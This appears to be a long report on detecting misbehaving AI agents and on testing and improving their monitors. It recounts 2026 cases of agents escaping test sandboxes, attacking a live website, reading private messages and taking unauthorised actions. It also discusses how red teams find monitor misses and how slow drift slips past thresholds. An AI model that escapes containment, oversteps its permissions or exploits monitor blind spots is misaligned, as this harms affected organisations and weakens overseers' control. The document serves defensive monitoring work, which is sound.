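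Less is known about the Anthropic and Meta breaches. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. A prompt response to an alarm seems unlikely given a gap of up to three months, but a company can know about an incident for weeks before disclosing it, as OpenAI did with Medicare. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists Meta among the companies whose agents escaped test environments in July and August, but this does not show who noticed the escapes.

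Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a well-known mathematics test, detected suspicious activity on its website. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, explains that the company Trajectory Labs had given about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Epoch set up a test address and a way for the agents to message its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages. The requests averaged more than three a second, a rate that even a simple threshold should detect.

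The Muse and Grok Bot cases involved products people were using, rather than tests. One Meta employee discovered that Muse had read their private messages when it reminded them to answer one, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta called such cases isolated and attributed several of the reported problems to hallucination. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, counted 31 attempts by two Grok Bots to open apps on its employees' accounts over five days, all of which failed.

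### The incidents that nobody has found

These cases are a small share of the incidents. By 1 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some came from tests in which staff tried to make a model misbehave, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

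Even a complete list of discovered incidents would be a poor guide to the undiscovered ones. Suppose 100 incidents are noisy, like the one at Epoch, and people discover half of them. Another 900 are quiet, like the Medicare breach, and people discover 1%. Noisy incidents would then make up 50 of the 59 discovered cases, or about 85%, but only 10% of all incidents. A team that tuned its alarms on those 59 cases would mainly prepare for the kind of incident people already notice.

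The list also can't give a detection rate, because it leaves out the incidents that nobody found. A company that looks for incidents in two separate ways can make a rough estimate. Suppose its alarms found 40 incidents, a later search found 100, and both found 20 of the same incidents. The search found half of the incidents that the alarms had caught. If it also found half of all the others, there were about 200 incidents, and about 80 remain undiscovered. But if the alarms and the search use similar models, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher.

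Researchers who check every test run avoid part of this problem because they know how many runs there were. Cross cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 14%). Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where it could not complete the task otherwise. Neither figure measures how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and both depend on the researchers recognising bad behaviour when they see it.

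## How should a monitor be tested against red-team behaviour?

The UK's AI Security Institute could calculate how often agents took unauthorised action because it knew how many test runs there had been. A company can test a monitor in the same way by having a red team produce bad sessions, mixing them with harmless ones, and counting how many of each raise an alarm. The result depends heavily on which sessions the company includes and when it sets the alarm threshold.

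### Fixing the threshold first

Before anyone sees a test result, the team should write down the monitor's prompt, its threshold, and the version of the language model it uses. The team should also decide how to count awkward cases, such as an attack the agent attempted but failed to complete. Abbasi and colleagues scored failed attacks separately.

Suppose the team wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It scores 10,000 harmless sessions and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Because those sessions are only a sample, the true rate will usually be between 0.05% and 0.17%. At the company with 100,000 sessions a day, that means between 50 and 170 false alarms a day. The team should therefore measure the false-positive rate again during the test, on harmless sessions it did not use to set the threshold, and report it alongside the miss rate.

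If the monitor does badly on the test, the team will want to adjust the threshold and try again. That is reasonable, but it turns the old test sessions into tuning data, so the next test needs new ones.

### Holding out whole families of attack

If a team divides its attacks at random into a tuning set and a test set, most of the test attacks will closely resemble attacks in the tuning set. Ten password thefts, for example, may differ only in their file names. Abbasi and colleagues cite MCPShield, a study of agent detectors in which random splits raised AUROC by up to 25.8 points out of 100 compared with splits that kept all examples of a task in the same set.

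To test a monitor on new behaviour, the team can hold out a whole family of attacks, meaning a group with the same goal and a similar method. Say the team has collected password thefts, leaks of customer data, deleted backups, faked test results and unauthorised purchases. It removes every password theft from the examples, signatures and prompt, tunes the monitor on the other four families, and then counts how many thefts the monitor misses. It does the same for each family in turn. The team should report the five miss rates separately, because an average of 30% could mean 30% in every family, or 15% in four and 90% in the fifth.

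The test will be too easy if the team defines families too narrowly. If thefts by email and thefts by upload count as separate families, for example, a monitor tuned on one will probably catch the other. The team can also hold out everything one red team produced, which would show whether the monitor relies on a shortcut such as the made-up domain in the second section.

It is harder to control what the language model behind a monitor was trained on. If its training data includes text from September 2026, that text may describe the attack on Hugging Face, in which case leaving the attack out of the monitor's prompt only partly holds it out.

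### Ordering the data by time

Testers can also tune a monitor on sessions from before a certain date and test it on later ones. Researchers have studied this method most thoroughly for Android malware. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that many published detectors' F1 scores, which ran as high as 0.99, were inflated because the test data were in the wrong time order or contained an unrealistic share of malware. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only if both are.)

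Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in an extended version, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They give three rules for a realistic test:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- Harmless and malicious apps in each part of the test must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in real use, which they put at 10%.

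A classifier using DREBIN's features had an F1 of 0.85 with random splits, but only 0.47 when the researchers trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 to 2018. The F1 of a deep-learning version fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the fact that a random split is likely to put at least one member of every malware family into the training data, while a detector in real use has to classify apps from families that did not exist when it was trained. Time order probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because the random splits also provided several times as much training data. The test also left the detector without retraining for four years, which few companies would do.

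The share of malware in the test set also affected the F1 score. One DREBIN classifier, trained and tested in time order, scored 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.80 when 90% were.

Newer work supports the findings of *TESSERACT*. *LAMDA* (2025) tested four common types of malware detector on apps from as late as 2025. All four did well on apps from the same period as their training data and declined sharply as the time gap grew. On an older dataset the decline was modest, so the size of the effect depends on the data. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that a single split date can give a good result by chance. It recommends rolling windows, in which the team might train on January to June and test on July, then train on February to July and test on August.

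The rule that attacks and harmless sessions should come from the same period is easy to break with agents. Suppose the attacks date from spring, the company then gives its agents a calendar tool, and the harmless sessions date from autumn. A monitor can score well by learning to treat sessions that use the calendar tool as harmless.

Time-ordered tests and held-out families measure two different quantities defined in the first section. A held-out family estimates D_new, the detection rate on new kinds of attack. A time-ordered test mixes old and new kinds in the proportions in which they appeared, so it estimates D_all. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) similarly distinguishes random from time-ordered splits, and says that only one of them answers "the question a deployment asks". It adds that a dataset collected at a single moment can't show change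 over time, however the team splits it. A company that wants to run a time-ordered test next year therefore needs to start saving dated sessions now.

### Harmless sessions and realistic base rates

The harmless half of the test needs as much care as the attacks. It should include hard negatives, such as backups, approved security tests and sessions in which the agent refused a harmful request. The team should report their false-positive rate separately from the rate for ordinary work, because it can then combine the two for any mix of sessions. If h is the share of hard negatives in real use,

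F = h × F_hard + (1 − h) × F_ordinary.

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of hard negatives and 0.05% of ordinary sessions, and a company runs 100,000 sessions a day. If hard negatives make up 1% of those sessions, the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.07%, or 70 false alarms a day. If they make up 5%, the rate is about 0.15%, or 150 false alarms a day, which exceeds a budget of 100. A test without hard negatives would have predicted 50 false alarms a day in both cases.

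Kan and colleagues left out ambiguous apps, which only a few virus scanners had flagged and which made up about 9% of the apps in their source archive. They did this to avoid putting detectors built around a different definition of malware at a disadvantage, but the omission probably made the task easier than it is in practice.

The team should then use the formula in the third section to recalculate precision for several realistic base rates, since nobody knows the true one. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99.9% in a test where half of the sessions are bad, but only 7% if one session in 10,000 is bad.

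### How many sessions are enough?

Suppose a red team runs 50 attacks and the monitor catches them all. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁵⁰. That chance drops to 5% when m is about 5.8%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 6%. The same calculation applies to false alarms. If n harmless sessions produce no alarm, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 3/n, as given in the third section, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such sessions. The table shows how many independent sessions are needed for several rates.

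| To show that the error rate is below | Sessions needed with no errors | Sessions needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

Fifty attacks is a realistic size for a careful test. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) describes a test of 14 commercial security products against 50 attacks, each running from the first intrusion to data theft. Even a product that stopped all 50 could have a true miss rate of nearly 6% on similar attacks.

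The calculation applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. If all 50 were password thefts, the result doesn't show whether the monitor would catch faked test results. If a team instead tests ten attacks from each of five held-out families, the sample size for new kinds of attack is still closer to five than to 50. A monitor that did well on all five families could still, at 95% confidence, do badly on up to 45% of families. Even the 45% figure assumes that future kinds of bad behaviour are a random draw from the same pool as the five, which is unlikely because people chose the five from what they already knew.

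### The red team's effort is part of the result

A red team's first attempts are usually its weakest, so a monitor tested only on first attempts looks stronger than it is. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of attempts at some attack. A red team that tries once will almost certainly report that the monitor works, but one that tries 50 times has a 64% chance of finding at least one miss, even if it learns nothing between attempts. A red team that does learn should find more. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured miss rate of one monitor varied widely with the set of attacks used to test it.

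Researchers in machine-learning security learned a similar lesson years earlier. They proposed many ways to protect image classifiers from manipulated pictures and reported good results against existing attacks. Other researchers then designed attacks for each defence, and many of the defences failed. Since then, the usual advice has been to test a defence against people who know how it works. Most evaluations of agent monitors still don't seem to do this, since only one of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adapt.

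A useful report includes how long the red team worked, how many attempts it made, what it knew about the monitor, and the miss rate at several points during the test. If the miss rate was still rising when the red team stopped, a more persistent team would presumably have pushed it higher. The final figure is more trustworthy if the rate had been flat for weeks, though a new idea could still change it.

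A miss on the fiftieth attempt may deserve less weight because, in real use, the 49 earlier attempts would have raised alarms, and reviewers might have stopped the attack. That is a good reason to also report the number of alarms before the first miss. But the argument assumes that reviewers act on alarms, and on 27 June OpenAI's responders let a run continue after an accurate one.

### Four sources of test behaviour

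A team can get bad sessions for a test in four main ways.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted attacks | How several monitors compare on exactly the same steps | How they handle steps that nobody put in the script |
| Red-team models | How the miss rate changes with variety and effort | How often a real agent would behave this way |
| Replays of real incidents | Whether a monitor catches something that really happened | Whether it catches the incidents that nobody noticed |
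| Harmless test cases planted in live traffic | Whether recording, scoring and review all work together | How the monitor handles real harm |

Red-team models can easily produce thousands of sessions, but if a single model writes them all, they may share habits of wording that a monitor can learn to detect instead of the behaviour itself. Replaying a real incident avoids this problem. For a fair result, the team should use the version of the monitor that existed before the incident and count all the agents involved as one incident, however many sessions they produced.

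In a planted test, an agent might copy a file of fake passwords to an outside address that the company secretly owns. The session passes through the same systems as every other session, so it can reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss, such as a machine that sends no records to the monitor.

Conventional security offers some evidence of what such tests find. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) reports on more than 338 million simulated attacks that the company ran in its customers' live systems. Those systems logged 58% of the attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. Rules and thresholds had no record to work on for the 42% that went unlogged, and another 44% were logged without an alert. Picus sells this kind of testing, and some of the attacks without an alert may have needed none because another defence had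 already blocked them. A team that knows what share of attacks its systems log and what share trigger alerts can tell whether it needs better records or better alarms.

Live exercises test the security team as well as the alarm. In 2026, red teams from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gained far-reaching control at two organisations that run critical infrastructure. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but testing the alarms alone would not have shown this difference between the teams.

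Frequent planted tests might lead reviewers to dismiss odd alarms as probable tests. In the third section's example, the threshold that met the alert budget caught 52% of known attacks and raised 5.2 true alarms a day. Five planted tests a day would add about 2.6 alarms, so a third of all true alarms would be tests. The company can reduce the risk of reviewers dismissing real attacks by planting fewer tests and by waiting until the reviewer has decided before revealing which alarms were tests.

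### MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

The best-known scripted tests of security products come from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Since 2018, its testers have copied the methods of real attack groups step by step and recorded which steps each product reports. For the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) chose Scattered Spider, a criminal group that abuses stolen identities and cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group.

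MITRE publishes the raw results without scores or rankings, so the numbers in advertisements are calculated by others, often the vendors themselves. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, counts only alerts that explain what the attacker was doing and how, and that appeared before the vendor changed any settings. Of the 11 products, three caught at least 89 of the 90 steps, the median product caught 33, and the weakest caught 10. One product caught 23 of the 28 steps in the Mustang Panda attack and none of the 62 in the Scattered Spider attack, a difference hidden by its total of 23 out of 90. The sample is also smaller than the number of steps suggests, because all 90 come from only two attacks.

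IT-Administrator calls MITRE's ATT&CK evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the attackers months in advance, so vendors can prepare their products. Vendors can also change settings during the test, and MITRE marks the detections that follow such a change. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that vendors in the 2024 round had a day between the two phases to make changes. A detection after a change shows that the vendor can set up the product to catch an attack it already knows about, which is useful to customers with the staff to do the same, but it isn't evidence that the product would have caught the attack without that preparation.

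Lex Crumpton, who leads the technical work at MITRE, partly answers this criticism in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*. MITRE publishes a list of techniques the test might include, but the vendors don't know which ones the testers will pick. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* also notes that attackers can carry out each technique in many ways. The test therefore partly holds out the details of the attack, but not its family.

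Until 2023 MITRE measured only detection, so a vendor could improve its results by making its product flag more. Since 2024 the tests have also included harmless activity that should not raise an alarm. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, a participant's account, reports 20 such cases in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* says this made it harder for vendors to simply turn up detection. William Booth, the general manager of the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had detected 100% of the attacks but with a false-positive rate of 90%, which would be 18 false alarms on 20 cases.

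In 2025, the 11 products raised 40 false alarms in total, by IT-Administrator's count. Three products caught nearly every step without raising any, so high detection did not require many false alarms on this test. One of the better detectors raised 12, and two weak detectors raised nine each. But MITRE's test has too few harmless cases to measure a false-positive rate. A product with no alarms on 20 of them could still have a true rate of 14%. At that rate, a company with 100,000 agent sessions a day would get 14,000 false alarms a day.

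The evaluations also cover less of the market than they used to. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that participation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, and that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that the team may have made the test too hard that year. Several large vendors have joined a new test by the British company SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027. SE Labs' testers also imitate known groups, and they follow each attack to the end, so they can tell whether a product stopped the attack or raised an alarm while it continued.

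### Random audits of sessions without an alarm

All of these tests cover only attacks that somebody has thought of. To look for others, a team can randomly sample sessions that raised no alarm and have people read them in full.

The difficulty is the number of sessions. If one in 10,000 of them is bad, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains at least one is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one (see the second section). At 100 sessions a day, this would take 300 days and leave no time for reviewing alarms. If they recognise only 80% of the bad sessions they read, they would need to read about 37,500.

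Even if the reviewers found nothing bad in 30,000 sessions, up to one session in 10,000 could still be bad, or about ten of the 100,000 sessions each day. The company in the running example has only ten bad sessions a day in total, so the audit could not rule out that its monitor misses all of them. Audits are much better at ruling out common failures. After 1,000 clean sessions, which take the reviewers ten days, the company can be fairly confident that its monitor misses no more than about 300 bad sessions a day.

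A team can find missed bad sessions with less reading if its audit samples more heavily where harm is more likely. Suppose a tenth of sessions involve passwords or customer data, and 80% of the missed bad sessions are among them. One in 1,250 of those sessions is then bad, so the team needs to read about 3,700 of them for a 95% chance of finding one, instead of 30,000 sampled from all sessions. To estimate the total number of missed bad sessions, the team must account for the share of each group it read. If it reads 4% of the sensitive sessions and 0.1% of the rest, each bad session it finds represents 25 in the sensitive group and 1,000 elsewhere. It should keep reading some of the rest, because its idea of where harm is likely also comes from known cases.

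### From test attacks to real ones

Even if a monitor passes all of these tests, the results alone don't establish that it will catch real misbehaviour, and the company still has to argue that it will. Griffin and colleagues call a red team's attacks "proxies" for the behaviour that matters and give three differences between them. First, the attacks come from a different process than the agent acting on its ordinary instructions, and that process may produce sessions the agent never would. Second, the tests take place in safe environments that may not resemble the company's own systems. Third, the testers choose the harmful goal, whereas a real agent might do harm that no tester had specified.

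The tests can still be informative, but someone has to explain why results on the proxies support a conclusion about real use. Griffin and colleagues call this explanation a "legitimacy argument" and say that developers rarely spell one out. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all included such tests in recent system cards, the documents they publish about new models, so they presumably give the results some weight.

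The usual argument is that the test is conservative because the red team gets more help, or tries harder, than the company expects of a real agent. If the monitor still catches the red team's attacks, it should catch weaker ones too, with some margin for errors in the test.

Griffin and colleagues see two problems with this argument. First, the harsher the test, the easier it is to dismiss a bad result as unrealistic. If a monitor misses 20% of attacks by a very determined red team, the company can say that no real agent would try that hard. Second, if the company makes the test milder, it will find it harder to show that the test is still tougher than reality, especially since unnatural features of test attacks can raise or lower the miss rate. A company could partly address the first problem by announcing in advance what miss rate would make it delay a release. That would not help with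 the second, and Griffin and colleagues consider strong legitimacy arguments an open problem.

Pramod and colleagues think benchmark results probably overstate how safe a monitor makes its users, because nobody can list every harmful aim in advance. Kan and colleagues are more confident about malware tests and call a time-ordered test with the right share of malware "realistic". They have the advantage of testing on dated samples of malware that real attackers wrote, whereas a developer about to release a new agent has no record of the harm that agent will do.

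A company that has run agents for a year, saved dated sessions and audited some of them is in a better position because it can test its monitor on real misbehaviour. But Griffin and colleagues point out that the old agent's misbehaviour is only a proxy for what a new model would do, so the company would need a new argument every time it replaced the model.

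## What helps besides moving the threshold?

A company may find in testing that its monitor misses too many attacks at every threshold that produces few enough alarms for its reviewers to check. It can then make other changes, such as adding a second monitor, restricting what the agent can access, or combining evidence from several sessions.

### Recalibrating on recent traffic

The smallest change is to reset the threshold on recent harmless sessions, as in the sixth section. One way to do this is to give each new session a conformal p-value, which compares its score with those of n harmless sessions:

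p = (1 + number of harmless sessions that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose a company has scored 999 harmless sessions, and four of them score at least as high as a new one. The new session's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the company raises an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less, this session triggers one. Bates, Candès and colleagues explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that at most 1% of harmless sessions will then trigger an alarm, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as those sessions come from the same source as the 999.

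That 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 sessions the company might have drawn. The true rate for any one set is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues give a stricter version that holds for nearly all sets, but it reduces detection somewhat.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) tested the method on language models that screen emails for phishing. With a target of 1% false positives, other ways of setting the threshold missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3 points in the worst case. The conformal thresholds stayed within the target. At 100,000 sessions a day, a 3-point overshoot would mean 3,000 extra false alarms.

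The guarantee weakens when traffic changes. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that the false-alarm rate can exceed its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If a new tool shifts the distribution of harmless scores by 2% on this measure, a false-alarm rate set at 0.1% could rise to 2.1%.

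The method doesn't guarantee how many bad sessions it will catch. In the second section's model, an alarm at p ≤ 0.001 is about the same as a threshold of 3.09, which catches 5.6% of the new behaviour. A monitor can even meet its false-alarm limit by never raising an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set monitors that predict failures by AI agents to a false-alarm limit of 10%, and in 25 of 48 experimental runs they raised no alerts because their scores were too coarse. So many successful sessions had reached the highest risk level that raising alerts at that level would have exceeded the limit.

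### Extreme values and slow drift

With 999 harmless sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the company can't use them to set a limit of one false alarm in 10,000. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, get around this by studying how quickly the highest scores thin out. For most distributions, the scores above a high level t follow roughly the same family of curves. The threshold for a false-positive rate q is then

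z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1),

where n is the number of sessions, N is the number that score above t, and σ and γ describe the curve. If γ is 0, the formula becomes z = t + σ × ln(N/(qn)).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless sessions score above 60, by 5 points on average. If γ is 0, the threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 is

60 + 5 × ln(20 / 0.1) ≈ 86.

If γ is really 0.1, that threshold will raise about twice as many false alarms as planned, and 20 high scores are too few to tell the two values of γ apart.

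Siffer and colleagues tested the method on recorded network traffic, measuring the share of packets that try to open a connection. It caught 86% of attack traffic with a false-positive rate under 4%. That false-positive rate would be far too high for the company's alert budget, although part of it came from flagging all traffic in each suspicious 50-millisecond window. The method set the threshold without examples of attacks, but the researchers used their knowledge of attacks to choose a measure that rises during network scans.

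Their second algorithm handles changing traffic by comparing each value with the average of recent values that raised no alarm. Slow harmful change can therefore become part of the average. Suppose the company raises an alarm when an agent's daily uploads exceed their average over the last ten days by 20 MB, and the uploads grow by 3 MB every day. The average lags by five and a half days, so the uploads are always 16.5 MB above it and no alarm goes off. After 100 days the agent is sending 300 MB a day more than at the start. Also comparing the uploads with those from a fixed period that people have reviewed would catch this, but it would raise alarms about legitimate growth too.

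### A cheap monitor before an expensive one

In a cascade, a cheap and sensitive monitor checks everything, and a more careful one checks only what the first has flagged. If D₁ and F₁ are the first monitor's detection and false-positive rates, and D₂ and F₂ are the shares of its true and false alarms that the second confirms, then

D = D₁ × D₂ and F = F₁ × F₂.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured rates for a cascade that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The first stage answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. The second stage uses the same language model but lets it reason before answering. The "overeager" actions in the table are real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised.

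| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore confirms about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true alarms about overeager actions. The sample had only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be from 9% to 30%. The rates are per action, so a harmless session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors are independent. Anthropic can tolerate wrongful blocks because the agent usually tries another approach after one.

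Adding a second stage to check alarms, like the AI reviewer in the third section, lets the first stage keep a low threshold, but a test on known attacks can hide the benefit. In the second section's model, suppose the first stage has a threshold of 1.5 and the second confirms the same shares of alarms as Anthropic's. Together, the two stages raise about 31 false alarms per 10,000 harmless sessions and catch 88% of known attacks. A single monitor with that many false alarms looks slightly better on known attacks, catching 90%, but it catches only 11% of the new behaviour, compared with 44% for the two stages. If the second stage confirms only a quarter of the new cases it checks, the two stages catch 12.5% of the new behaviour, hardly more than the single monitor.

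The second stage can't recover anything the first has dismissed. Even if Anthropic's second stage made no mistakes, the cascade would miss 6.6% of the overeager actions. Li and colleagues report that removing the first stage in Uber's benchmark tests avoided such misses but raised the cost by 29% and the average delay from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds.

A less demanding option is to send the second stage a random sample of the sessions the first stage dismisses. If the first stage flags 8.5% of 100,000 sessions a day, the second already reads 8,500. Adding 1% of the rest would give it about 915 more a day, and the team would learn from them what kinds of session the first stage wrongly dismisses.

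### Several monitors and shared mistakes

A company can also run two monitors side by side and raise an alarm if either one flags a session. If each misses 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for misses that aren't independent. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the joint miss rate is

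m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

With two miss rates of 20%, a correlation of 0.4 raises the joint miss rate from 4% to 10.4%.

Two monitors also raise more false alarms than one. In the second section's model, keeping the total at 10 per 10,000 harmless sessions limits each monitor to 5, so both need a threshold of 3.29 instead of 3.09. The table assumes the two monitors never raise a false alarm on the same session. If they sometimes do, the team can lower both thresholds slightly.

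| Monitors | Correlation of misses | Known attacks caught | New behaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 82% | 5.6% |
| Two | 0 | 94% | 7.2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 91% | 6.5% |
| Two | 0.4 | 87% | 5.8% |
| Two | 0.6 | 83% | 5.1% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second monitor adds almost nothing on known attacks and makes detection of the new behaviour slightly worse.

Measured correlations between language models are high enough to matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth is

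k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5.

Judging sentences is a different task from reading traces, but a study of monitors reached a similar conclusion. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 language models as monitors of computer code. The competent monitors' scores had an average correlation of 0.58, against 0.18 for the weak ones, and no selected panel beat the best single monitor on new data. Misses, counted as yes or no, usually correlate less than the underlying scores. Two good monitors agree partly because both find the obvious attacks, so a team that picks monitors for their disagreement may end up with bad ones.

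It is less clear whether buying models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Monitors that receive different information are probably a better choice, such as one that reads the trace and one that reads the operating system's log.

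Whatever the team chooses, it should test the monitors together. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards for chat models and compared the combination's performance with an estimate based on testing each safeguard alone. Wherever the data could show a difference, the estimate overstated how well the combination handled attacks. It also predicted that the combination would refuse 60% of the harmless prompts in a set designed to measure wrongful refusals, but the actual figure was 83%.

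### Alarms that need no model of the attack

A decoy is a fake credential or file that no legitimate task requires. For example, a company can put a fake access key where an intruder might look and raise an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. The company doesn't need to know how the person or agent found the key or what they planned to do.

Decoy credentials should cause few false alarms if the alarm goes off only when someone tries to use one. If reading one were enough, a backup program would set off the alarm whenever it copied the folder. Anthropic describes an agent that began searching configuration files for other access tokens after a login error. If such an agent finds 20 credentials, five of them decoys, and tries three at random, it has a 60% chance of setting off the alarm. An agent that deletes a database with its own credentials will not set it off. Decoys also fail if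 the agent recognises them, and the company using them has to keep them believable as its systems change.

An authorisation check compares an action with what the user allowed, rather than with past attacks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server, so the classifier should block the deletion whether the agent was careless, misunderstood the request, or was following instructions planted by an attacker. The check still relies partly on knowledge of past trouble, since its default settings include more than twenty rules about what to block.

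The main weakness of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is deciding what counts as permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial fix, in which the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user with a good reason to take such an action must run the command personally or leave auto mode.

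People are bad at reviewing every action an agent takes, so requiring human approval is a weak alternative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automatic alternative to human approval, blocked 89% of them. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is some of the most direct evidence that repeated requests make reviewers less careful, though the testers weren't protecting their own work and Anthropic sells auto mode.

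In Help Net Security's interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, says that requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents. He recommends automatic approval for reading data within an agreed scope, tighter checks on reversible changes, and human approval for irreversible ones.

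Limits on access go further by making some harm impossible. If the disk-space agent in the first section can delete only log files and can't connect to outside addresses, it can't send out the passwords. A blocked attempt is also a useful alarm. But limits don't prevent harm that an agent can do within its permissions, and they work only if they are set correctly. Assaraf mentions a Gemini agent that entered three real systems because a configuration error had given a security test internet access.

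People also loosen limits that get in their way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, so Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest ones.

### Adding up weak signals

Cumulative-sum detection, a method from factory quality control, lets several slightly suspicious sessions raise an alarm together. It keeps a running total for each account. After a session with score x, the new total is

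S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k),

and the company raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. The allowance k makes the total shrink during ordinary work, and the total never falls below zero.

In the second section's model, a natural choice for k is 0.75, halfway between the mean scores of harmless sessions and the new behaviour. With h at 3.5, harmless work sets off roughly one false alarm per 1,000 sessions, as it does with a single-session threshold of 3.09. Here is an account that starts to show the new behaviour:

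| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Running total | 0.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 3.20 | 4.15 |

No score comes near the single-session threshold of 3.09, but the running total passes its threshold of 3.5 in the fifth session. When every session shows the new behaviour, the running total takes about five sessions on average to raise an alarm, while the single-session threshold takes about 18.

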